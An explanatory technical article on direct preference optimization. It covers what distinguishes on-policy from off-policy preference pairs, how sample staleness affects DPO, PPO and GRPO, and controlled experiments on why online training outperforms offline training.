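# On-policy and off-policy preference pairs in direct preference optimization

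## What DPO trains on and what makes a pair on-policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one of them marked as better, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it soon became a popular final step in training chat models. The two responses can come from any source, including the model being trained, another model, or a person. Researchers disagree about how much the source matters, partly because papers use the same terms differently.

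### From comparisons to a loss

A language model assigns each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), each conditional on the text before it. Researchers call this distribution the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Before DPO, the model normally goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which trainers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the weights to minimise the average of $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$. SFT trains the model to imitate these responses without showing it examples of what to avoid, but DPO depends heavily on it. When Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, skipped SFT and applied DPO directly to a pre-trained 7-billion-parameter model, the model failed to learn from the feedback at all.

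People often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, so preference data record only which response won. To turn wins into something a computer can optimise, RLHF and DPO usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, a labeller prefers the first with probability

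$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing.

RLHF fits a reward model, a network that outputs a score, to the comparisons. It then trains the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

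Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen model that is usually the SFT checkpoint. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on text that is unlikely under the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the model can drift to text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

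This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words: take the reference model, multiply each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the total is 1. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward lead of 0.2 multiplies a response's odds against its rival by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The trouble is $Z(x)$, the rescaling factor, which is a sum over every response the model could write. The step that made DPO possible was to solve the equation for the reward instead, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and to put that into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels. What is left is the probability of the label in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and DPO minimises its negative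 logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big],\qquad\text{where }\hat r=\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\text{ for each response.}$$

The winner, or chosen response, is $y_w$, and the loser, or rejected response, is $y_l$. The average runs over the training pairs. The quantity $\hat r$ is a response's implicit reward, which is positive if training has made the response more likely than under the reference model and negative if less likely. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the gap between the two implicit rewards into a predicted chance that the labeller prefers $y_w$. With a small $\beta$, the probabilities must change a lot before the loss falls much. The gradient weights each pair by $\sigma$ applied to the loser's implicit reward minus the winner's, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely change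 it, and pairs in the wrong order change it most.

### One pair in numbers

The loss needs only four numbers per pair, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the trained model and the reference model, as shown in the original implementation's code, which Lambert reproduces in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. For example, if the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110, the rejected response is about 22,000 times as likely under that model. This example uses $\beta=0.1$, as Tunstall and colleagues did. The trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$.

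If training moves the log-probabilities to −115 for the chosen response and −125 for the rejected one, the implicit rewards become $0.1\times 5=0.5$ and $0.1\times(-15)=-1.5$. The gap is then 2.0, the loss is $-\log\sigma(2.0)=0.127$, and the weight on this pair's gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12.

If both responses instead become less likely, with log-probabilities ending at −125 and −135, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −2.5. The gap is still 2.0, so the loss is still 0.127, even though the trained model is about 150 times less likely than the reference model to write the response the labeller preferred.

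A low loss also does not guarantee that the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. If training stops with log-probabilities of −117 for the chosen response and −114 for the rejected one, the implicit rewards (0.3 and −0.4) rank the pair correctly, but the rejected response is still 20 times as likely. This is common in practice. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that, after training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the pairs their DPO models had trained on.

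The RLHF objective averages over responses that the current model writes, so it requires sampling from that model. The DPO loss averages over whatever pairs the trainer supplies. If preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and there were unlimited pairs covering every response, DPO would have the same optimum whatever the source of the pairs. Real datasets hold only a few responses per prompt, so the source can make a difference, because how the model changes on all other responses depends on how the network generalises.

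### The writer, the age of the sample and the labeller

"On-policy" may refer to any of three separate facts about a pair: which model wrote the responses, how many updates ago it wrote them, and who judged them.

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities GPT-2 Large assigned to summaries based on GPT-2 Large and to summaries by a different model, PaLM 2 S. GPT-2 Large assigned clearly lower probability to the PaLM 2 S summaries, for both preferred and less preferred summaries. The researchers call this kind of mismatch the initial distribution shift because it exists before training begins.

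Guo and colleagues use "gradual shift" for the mismatch that develops as responses age. A response sampled from the starting checkpoint comes from the current model only on the first update, because every update changes the weights. They therefore call learning on-policy only if both responses come from the current weights, so a dataset sampled from the starting checkpoint counts as off-policy once training is under way. Their overview of earlier methods uses the term more loosely, describing iterative DPO, which samples in rounds, as using on-policy generation. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, count samples from the SFT model as on-policy and note in a footnote that the traditional reinforcement learning literature does not. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented post-training recipe, calls a dataset "strictly on-policy" if the SFT model generated one response in each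 pair and other models generated the other.

A preference pair is on-policy if both responses came from the model being trained, including its starting checkpoint. It is strictly on-policy if both came from the current weights. The looser definition is more practical because most DPO training uses pairs fixed in advance. In an off-policy pair, both responses came from other models, human writers or a fixed dataset. *Tulu 3* also uses pairs with one response from the model being trained and one from another source, which are neither on-policy nor off-policy.

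A person, a reward model, a prompted language model or, in mathematics, a program that checks the final answer can label any pair, regardless of who wrote the responses or when. Changing only the labeller can change the result. Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to re-rank their models' own samples and got markedly better models. A reward model is usually trained on responses from one set of models and then used to score responses from another, so its scores may be least reliable on the new kinds of text that a model starts to write as it changes.

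This makes some comparisons hard to interpret. In the main experiments by Guo and colleagues, offline DPO used existing datasets with human labels, while online DPO used fresh samples labelled by a large language model, PaLM 2-L. The two setups therefore differed in the source of the responses, their age and the labeller. The AI labeller agreed with human preferences about 71% of the time on average, so AI and human labels were not interchangeable.

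### From a fixed dataset to fresh samples at every step

The training regimes in use differ mainly in how often they copy the trained weights to the model that writes the responses. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places them on a single scale by $s$, the number of training updates between copies.

| Regime | Who writes the responses | Age of the samples in use | When labelling happens |
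|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, fixed dataset | Other models or people | Never the model's own | Before training |
| Offline DPO, one-shot sampling ($s=\infty$) | The starting checkpoint | Grows until training ends | Before training |
| Iterative DPO | The model from the end of the last round | Up to one full round | Between rounds |
| Semi-online DPO ($s=5$, 10 or 100) | The model as of the last refresh | At most $s-1$ updates | During training |
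| Online DPO ($s=1$) | The current weights | None | During training |

"Offline" can refer to either of the table's top two rows, and papers do not always specify which. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline baseline samples from the starting checkpoint, so its pairs are on-policy in the loose sense. Guo and colleagues' offline baseline uses datasets collected from other models. The gap between "offline" and "online" therefore measures staleness in the first paper, and the combined effect of staleness, authorship and labelling in the second.

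*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) gives a typical recipe for iterative DPO. It divides a set of prompts into three parts for three rounds, and in each round the model from the previous round generates eight responses to every prompt. Semi-online DPO refreshes the generating model far more often. With $s=10$, the model receives new weights every 10 updates, or about 150 times over the 1,500 updates that Lanchantin and colleagues ran on chat prompts. A larger $s$ is more practical because many machines can generate responses in parallel from one frozen copy. The reference model can be refreshed too or left fixed, and Lanchantin and colleagues tried both.

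In online DPO, as Guo and colleagues run it, the current model writes two responses to a prompt at each training step, the labeller picks one, and one gradient step on the ordinary DPO loss updates the weights. The text of the responses also depends on the weights, but the gradient is computed as if the responses were fixed. The loss is therefore the same in every row of the table.

Self-sampling limits which pairs can exist. For math problems, Lanchantin and colleagues paired a random correct answer from the model with a random incorrect one. If the model's answers to a problem were all correct or all incorrect, they could not form a pair and skipped the problem in training. A dataset that includes answers from other sources can supply a correct answer to a problem the model always fails.

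DPO competes with online methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in RLHF. PPO samples responses from the model, scores them with a reward model, and makes tokens more or less likely depending on whether the outcome was better than a learned estimate of the expected outcome. It limits how far the ratio of new to old token probabilities can influence an update, so it can take a few steps on slightly stale samples before sampling again.

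Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use the learned estimate. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each response by its reward minus the group's average. Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only on samples from the current weights, because the proof that supports PPO's correction for samples from earlier weights does not apply to a score for the whole response.

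### Away from self-sampling and back

DPO as first outlined was close to on-policy. For each prompt, two completions are sampled from the reference model, people label them, and the model is trained on the resulting pairs. Rafailov and colleagues departed from this in their experiments because they lacked the data. Their summarization pairs came from a different SFT model trained in a similar way, and their dialogue pairs came from a large model whose identity they did not know. For dialogue, they first fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the text in the pairs. DPO still won about 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 57% for PPO, so early on there was little reason to think that using pairs from other models was a handicap.

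The next datasets were deliberately not tied to any particular model. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) released *UltraFeedback*, which has 63,967 prompts. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. If one family of models wrote all the good answers, a model trained on them could learn to favor that family's style rather than quality, so they mixed sizes and generations within each family. Tunstall and colleagues then took the highest-scored response for each prompt as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected, and trained Zephyr-7B on these pairs in a few hours without sampling any responses from it. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr-7B scored 7.34, compared with 6.86 for Llama2-Chat,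 a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with RLHF.

Self-sampling returned in 2024, when Guo and colleagues and *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reported that online training beat offline training. Meng and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced its responses. For their instruction-tuned models, they generated five new responses per prompt from the starting checkpoint and used PairRM, a small ranking model, to pick the best and the worst. They did this once, before training, and called it "closer to" on-policy. Large recipes now often combine sources. The base preference data for *Tulu 3* had 96,911 pairs generated by other models and 19,444 in which one response came from the SFT model. GPT-4o labelled all of them.

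### How experiments score the result

The most common benchmark in this literature is AlpacaEval 2.0. For each of its 805 questions, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with a baseline answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The plain win rate favours long answers, so most papers report a length-controlled win rate. The correction can be large. In the leaderboard figures that Meng and colleagues give, it raises Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were short, from 29.1% to 40.5%.

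Rafailov and colleagues found in the original DPO paper that GPT-4, under a simple prompt, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. DPO's summaries beat PPO's in 47% of comparisons under that prompt, 54% under a prompt that also asked about conciseness, and 58% with human raters. Results also vary between versions of GPT-4. When Lanchantin and colleagues scored the same models with two versions, the length-controlled gain of offline DPO over its starting checkpoint was about 26 points with one and about 17 with the other. Differences of two or three points between sources of pairs therefore deserve little weight unless they recur across judges. Evaluation is also somewhat circular when GPT-4 judges a model trained on UltraFeedback, because that model learned from GPT-4's scores.

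Some experiments report the average score from a reward model instead. This score takes little compute and is sensitive to small changes. In a controlled problem, where the experimenter defines the true reward, it is also exact. In other settings, it is affected by the reward model's mistakes, which a policy trained against a reward model may have learned to exploit.

Scores of either kind are easier to interpret alongside the KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward against KL for 22 training runs, reasoning that a slightly higher reward is not clearly better if it comes with a much higher KL. The implicit reward used in the DPO loss, averaged over the trained model's own responses, is exactly $\beta$ times this divergence. Measuring the divergence therefore requires fresh samples from the trained model, even if every training pair came from another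 source.

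## Controlled problems that show when sampling from the model helps

With real preference data, nobody knows the true reward, and pairs collected from other models differ from the model's own samples in several ways. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses problems in which the researchers chose both the reward and the data. This let them look for the conditions under which new samples from the model help, instead of measuring an average effect across a benchmark's tasks.

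They expected the answer to depend on two conditions. The first is whether the reward peaks at responses the reference model already writes often or at ones it hardly ever writes. The second is how much the preference data overlaps with the reference model, which they measure by the probability of the dataset's responses under that model. This overlap is a rough version of the coverage conditions that appear in proofs about DPO.

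### A bandit problem and three length tasks

A bandit problem is the simplest setting in reinforcement learning: the learner makes one choice, receives a reward, and the episode ends. In this one, the prompt is a single token from a vocabulary of 100, and the response is a string of 10 tokens from the same vocabulary. The policy is a transformer with 0.9 million parameters. If the tokens are numbered 0 to 99, the reference model's probabilities follow a long-tailed curve centred near token 15, and each token $a$ in the response earns one of two rewards:

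$$R_1(a)=e^{-\left(\frac{a-70}{10}\right)^2},\qquad R_2(a)=e^{-\left(\frac{a-20}{10}\right)^2}.$$

The reward for a response is the average reward of its ten tokens. $R_2$ peaks close to where the reference model puts most of its probability, and $R_1$ peaks far out in the tail of the model's distribution. By these formulas, the reference model is about eight times as likely to write token 20 as token 70, so it is about a billion times as likely to write token 20 ten times in a row as token 70 ten times in a row.

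The length tasks use real language models but keep a hand-made reward that depends only on the response's length. PPO and the other online methods use a reward model trained on preference pairs, while the researchers track the true reward.

| Task | Preferred response | Reward peak under the reference model | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shorter one | Unlikely | Overlaps with the reference model |
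| Mode Length | The one closer to the average length, 203 | Likely | Overlaps with the reference model |
| Skew Length | The shorter one | Unlikely | Mostly much shorter than the reference model's responses |

In the Skew Length data, 95% of the responses are cut to a random, usually short length, and the other 5% are ordinary samples from the SFT model. None of the tasks tests a case where the reward peak is likely under the model but the data lie far from it. A capable chat model trained on pairs from quite different models may be in that position, which limits what we can conclude about off-policy pairs from these tasks.

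### Two ways to make samples stale

The online methods all run the same loop. The current model generates $B$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the trainer splits them into mini-batches of size $M$ and takes one gradient step on each. The model then generates new responses. With $M$ fixed at 64, setting $B=64$ means every step uses samples from the current weights. With $B=256$, the trainer takes four steps per batch, and the last step uses samples that are three updates old. Each response is still used in only one step.

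The other control is $T$, the number of passes over a batch before the trainer discards it. With $B=64$ and $T=8$, the last of the eight steps also uses samples that are seven updates old, but the model has already trained on them seven times. Raising $T$ therefore increases both staleness and reuse, while raising $B$ increases only staleness.

The number of updates between refreshes, which Lanchantin and colleagues call $s$, is $T\times B/M$. The largest batch in the Min Length runs with PPO corresponds to $s=4$, which means more frequent refreshes than in any semi-online DPO setting they tried.

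### Fresh samples matter when the peak is far away

Tajwar and colleagues ran the bandit test with best-of-N, which samples N responses to a prompt (here, ten) and fine-tunes on the one with the highest reward. With the same total number of samples, frequent small batches led to faster learning and a higher reward than infrequent large ones. Large batches slowed learning considerably under $R_1$ and much less under $R_2$. They also raised the peak KL divergence between the model being trained and the model that generated the samples, so the larger batches were further off-policy.

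PPO showed the same pattern on the length tasks. On Min Length, runs with $B=64$ or 128 improved the reward model's score faster than runs with 192 or 256, and fresher samples led to shorter responses. On Mode Length, batch size made almost no difference. On Skew Length, where the model has to move furthest, the gaps in reward-model score between batch sizes at a given step were much larger than on Min Length. REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression (RWR) gave similar results, apart from some unstable runs. REINFORCE makes each sample more or less likely according to its normalised reward, while RWR fine-tunes on all samples but gives high-reward ones exponentially more weight.

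Tajwar and colleagues also tested the pattern on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences and is closer to ordinary chat training. A Pythia-1.4B model wrote two responses to each prompt, and AlpacaFarm's reward model, used as the true reward, marked the better one. RWR and REINFORCE both reached a higher true reward with smaller $B$. The researchers had reason to expect this, because preference labels tend to favour responses longer than those in human-written data, which puts the reward peak away from what an SFT model usually writes. By that argument, most chat training resembles Min Length more than Mode Length. But the AlpacaFarm test varied only how fresh the samples were, so it supports the benefit of fresh samples but does not test whether that benefit depends on where the peak is.

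Reusing each batch did less harm than the staleness caused by large batches. On Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one. Given the same number of samples, Best-of-N did better with two passes than with one, but it did worse when the number of passes grew too large. On Skew Length, two or four passes worked better than one, but PPO became unstable at eight. On the bandit problem, RWR's results varied irregularly with the number of passes. It learned faster with five passes than with two, and faster with ten than with seven.

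The researchers attribute the difference between PPO and best-of-N to PPO's limit on the probability ratio, which keeps very stale samples out of the gradient. Best-of-N has no such limit, so it keeps raising the probability of old samples, which pulls the model back towards its earlier policy. Moderate reuse is still worthwhile if sampling takes a lot of compute, because a second step on the same responses requires no new generation.

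### Combining fresh samples with a push away from the loser

PPO and REINFORCE also differ from best-of-N and RWR in that they lower the probability of responses that score below average, which Tajwar and colleagues call a negative gradient. Best-of-N and RWR only raise probabilities, by different amounts. DPO has a negative gradient too, since its loss falls when the rejected response becomes less likely. So does IPO, a variant of DPO that trains the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of always favouring a wider gap.

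With a fixed dataset, the negative gradient helped in much the same cases as fresh samples did. On Min Length and Skew Length, DPO produced far shorter responses than SFT trained only on the chosen responses, and the two methods did about equally well on Mode Length. DPO also gained more than this kind of SFT on AlpacaFarm, and on UltraFeedback with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In the bandit problem, adding a term that lowered the probability of the losing responses brought best-of-N close to IPO. One exception was a simpler one-token version with $R_2$, where best-of-N beat IPO. The probability taken from a rejected response does not always go to the chosen one.

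To combine the two ingredients, the researchers ran online versions of DPO and IPO, which they call on-policy, and ranked several responses per prompt by reward. The table below shows the results at the end of training, with the reported spread in parentheses. The bandit column is for IPO and the length columns are for DPO.

| Method | Bandit with $R_1$, reward (higher is better) | Min Length, final length (lower is better) | Skew Length, final length (lower is better) |
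|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 (0.04) | 1.0 (0.0) | 11.8 (14.0) |
| Online DPO or IPO | 0.92 (0.01) | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| PPO | 0.92 (0.01) | 20.5 (25.4) | 15.8 (11.1) |
| RWR on fresh samples | 0.88 (0.01) | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.8 (9.3) |

Online training with a negative gradient was best or tied for best in every column, which is evidence that the benefits of online sampling and the negative gradient add up. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that sampling exposes the model to more possible responses, and that contrasting the winning and losing responses gives a stronger signal from each batch. They do not conclude that online DPO will always beat PPO.

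The comparison between the first two rows matters most for the choice of pairs, and it is less one-sided than the overall conclusion. On Min Length, offline DPO reached the same final length as online DPO, even though the peak was in an unlikely region, but it took 1.3 hours instead of 0.4. On Skew Length, the final results differed because offline DPO levelled off early, but its runs varied a great deal, with a spread of 14.0 around an average of 11.8. The offline pairs in that task were also mostly truncated text that the reference model would rarely write, so the comparison changes the source of the responses as well as their age. The bandit result is the clearest, with a gap of 0.10 and a small spread. On Mode Length, all the methods performed about equally.

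The researchers recommend sampling from the current weights rather than repeatedly from the starting checkpoint, because the starting checkpoint may never generate anything near a distant peak. Pairs sampled from the starting checkpoint, which are on-policy only in the loose sense, would then miss the important region around that peak.

### How stale DPO's samples can be

Tajwar and colleagues varied staleness step by step for PPO, RWR, REINFORCE and best-of-N, but compared DPO mainly in its offline and online forms. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the settings in between in *Asynchronous RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the true preferences. The model generated enough responses for $N$ mini-batches, trained on each mini-batch in turn, and then generated again, so $N$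 is the same quantity as $B/M$. Each run lasted 256 updates, so $N=64$ allowed only four rounds of sampling, close to ordinary iterative DPO.

PPO did best with fully fresh samples and lost much of its performance as $N$ grew, although its results at $N=1$ and $N=2$ were nearly the same. Online DPO was the most robust to larger $N$. With $N=4$, it reached a higher win rate at a lower KL divergence, and at $N=64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. A baseline that sampled two responses and fine-tuned on the better one was not robust, so having two samples per prompt does not explain DPO's robustness. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss may be responsible.

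Larger policies tolerated stale samples better. With the 410-million-parameter policy, the runs at $N=16$ and $N=32$ ended far from the best results, but with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, even $N=64$ came close to them. Enlarging the reward model did not have this effect. Results from the small models in both papers may therefore overstate how much DPO suffers from stale samples, at least when the samples come from recent versions of the same model.

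PPO runs at every value of $N$ fell on roughly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence. Stale samples slowed progress along the curve but did not worsen the trade-off. Similarly, offline DPO took longer to reach the same result in Min Length.

GRPO appears to be more sensitive to stale samples than DPO. In *GAC* (2026), GRPO lost accuracy on reasoning benchmarks at a staleness setting of 16 and collapsed at 32. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of failure to importance weights, the ratios of new to old probability that correct for a change in policy. On stale samples, a few of these ratios become very large, so a handful of responses dominate the update. The DPO loss contains no ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the samples, which may partly explain why it is less sensitive.

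### Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

Tajwar and colleagues explain the benefits of fresh samples and negative gradients with a single idea, which concerns the direction of a KL divergence. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy from the RLHF objective. Writing the reward in terms of $\pi^*$, as in the derivation of DPO, turns that objective into

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

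The second term does not depend on $\pi$, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. This is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over responses from the model being trained. Supervised training on good responses minimises a forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over responses from the target. The forward KL becomes large if the model gives almost no probability to a response the target includes, so it favours covering every mode (peak) of the target. The reverse KL penalises the model mainly for what it writes, so the model can settle on one mode and neglect the others.

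That is the textbook contrast for a model too limited to match its target. Tajwar and colleagues show that the two directions also behave differently when the model could match the target exactly, because they take different routes there. For a distribution $p$ over a few categories, with target $q$ and learning rate $\eta$, one gradient step changes the log-probability of category $x$ as follows, up to a constant shared by all categories:

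$$\text{forward: } \eta\,\big(q(x)-p(x)\big),\qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\,p(x)\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right].$$

Suppose there are three possible responses. A is poor but likely, while B and C are equally desirable and B is already five times as likely as C. One step with $\eta=1$ gives these probabilities (rounded):

| Response | Start | Target | After a forward step | After a reverse step |
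|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The reverse step moves more probability away from A, and nearly all of it goes to B. After one step, the chance of a good response is 68%, compared with 53% after the forward step. Both methods reach the target with enough steps, but people usually stop training early to avoid overfitting, and then the faster method gives the better model.

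This example applies less directly to DPO than to PPO. Tajwar and colleagues prove that online reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, but DPO on fixed pairs does not do so exactly. For DPO and IPO, they prove that rejected responses can always be chosen so that training with the negative gradient widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses at least as fast as training without it. The proof does not show that the rejected responses in a given dataset meet this condition.

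Other researchers have since qualified the labels. In the example, B and C have equal target probabilities, but equal rewards would not produce that target. The optimal policy would keep the reference model's ratio between them, so B would stay five times as likely as C however long training runs. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make the general point that much of the loss of variety after reinforcement learning comes from the objective itself, and that lowering $\beta$ does not make the rarer of two equally good responses more likely relative to the other.

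In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that training with the reverse divergence can cause less forgetting than training with the forward one, which also contradicts the usual intuition. They trained simple distributions to acquire a new mode and measured how much overlap with the old one was lost. A single bell curve fit the intuition, losing 0.70 with the reverse divergence and 0.64 with the forward one. With two bell curves, which they consider closer to a language model, the loss was 0.12 with the forward divergence, while the reverse divergence left the old mode largely intact. In their language-model experiments, supervised training on responses sampled once from the initial model still caused substantial forgetting, but resampling at the start of each epoch reduced it considerably. Supervised training has no negative gradient, so the fresh samples helped on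 their own, even though they were not drawn at every step.

The reverse update is proportional to $p(x)$, so it does little to raise the probability of a response that the model almost never writes. Yet in the reward-location result, fresh samples helped most when the best responses were unlikely. These findings can both be true if the model reaches the best responses in stages. On Min Length, some samples are a little shorter than others, training shifts the model towards them, and the next batch contains shorter ones still. The bandit reward also gives partial credit. Under $R_1$, a token within ten places of the peak earns at least 0.37, and by the formulas above, between a third and a half of the reference model's responses contain at least one such token. None of these problems tests the harder case of a reward with an isolated peak.

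The direction of the divergence also does not explain where the extra information comes from. On the length tasks, the reward model that ranked the fresh samples was trained only on preference pairs that offline DPO could use directly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that sampling from the model cannot create new information about preferences. They find most support for the explanation that learning to judge a response is often easier than learning to write one. Under this explanation, a reward model learns the rule from the data more easily, and online training then searches only among policies that do well by that rule. This fits the Min Length result, where recognising and producing a short response are both easy and offline DPO eventually caught up. The bandit problem cannot test this explanation, because its online method received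 the true reward for every new sample and so had more information than the offline one.

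## Google DeepMind's tests of five explanations for the online advantage

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared online and offline training without giving online training the extra information it had in the bandit problem. Both started from the same model, minimised the same loss and depended on the same preference labels, but online training still produced better policies. The researchers tested five possible explanations: offline data cover too few responses, offline responses are too low in quality, offline policies are weak classifiers, the contrastive loss causes the gap, or the models are too small.

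### One set of labels, two training methods

Tang and colleagues used four public datasets of response pairs: OpenAI's summarization comparisons, Anthropic's separate sets of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the original labels and used it to relabel every pair. They treated this "golden" model's preferences as the true human preferences, which let them compare any two responses, including ones that no person had rated.

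Offline training applies the loss directly to the relabelled pairs. Online training first uses those pairs to train a smaller preference model, the proxy, which then labels new pairs generated by the policy at every step. The proxy and the policy each have 770 million parameters. All the models belong to Google's T5X family.

The main experiments use IPO instead of DPO. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac12\right)^2\right],$$

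which is lowest when the gap between the two log-ratios is exactly $1/(2\beta)$. At the baseline setting of $\beta=0.1$ the target is 5, so training tries to raise the winner's odds against the loser about 148-fold from their level under the SFT model, and no further. (This is the version in the paper's appendix. The main text gives the target as $\beta/2$, which would make a larger $\beta$ a weaker constraint, the opposite of what the researchers describe.) Tang and colleagues expect DPO to behave similarly, because the two losses had produced similar results in their earlier work.

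The researchers scored each policy by its win rate against a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts, with the golden model as judge. The opponent had trained online against the golden model, which made it a demanding baseline. The prompts came from the training data, so the experiments do not measure how well either method generalises to new prompts.

For both methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence from the SFT model, peaked, and then fell. This pattern is over-optimization, in which the policy keeps improving on the proxy or on the fixed pairs after it has stopped improving by the golden model's standard. Online training had the higher peak on all four datasets and generally won more often at the same KL divergence. The difference in peaks was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness.

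Tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. The offline results combine runs with three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and up to 20,000 steps, while the online results use one configuration and 4,000 steps. That configuration came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively for summarization, so tuning gave the online method some advantage on that task.

### Why the same labels should give the same policy

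In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment returns the true reward, but here the proxy reward model only extrapolates from the labels that offline training uses directly. Swamy and colleagues prove that training with a reward model and training directly on the labels produce the same policy under idealised conditions, where the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. This holds regardless of how many preference pairs there are or what they cover.

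They still found a gap between online and offline DPO. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same SFT checkpoint, human labels, DPO loss and number of gradient steps for both versions. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the SFT model and chose the best and worst with a reward model trained on the same labels. This version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the difference stayed roughly constant when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. They call the method online DPO, but all the sampling happens before training, so it amounts to one round of iterative DPO.

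### Replaying an online run out of order

Over thousands of steps, an online policy trains on responses from a long series of slightly different models. A fixed dataset may simply lack those responses. Tang and colleagues call this the data coverage hypothesis, using "coverage" for the variety of responses in the data and not for the density ratios that appear in proofs. They tested it by giving offline training everything the online run had seen:

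1. They ran online IPO as usual and saved every batch, with its 32 prompts, the pairs of responses and the proxy's labels.
2. They went back to the SFT checkpoint and trained on the saved batches in their original order.
3. They shuffled the saved data at random and trained from the SFT checkpoint again, trying several learning rates and values of $\beta$.

As a check, step 2 trains from the same weights on the same data in the same order, which should reproduce the online run exactly even though the policy no longer generates anything. But the learning curves diverged drastically if the same text was split into different tokens, or if one or two batches were missing. Once the data matched token for token, the training statistics agreed to within about 0.1% for most of the run, and the final policies performed similarly. Online training therefore has no benefit beyond the data it produces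 and the order of that data.

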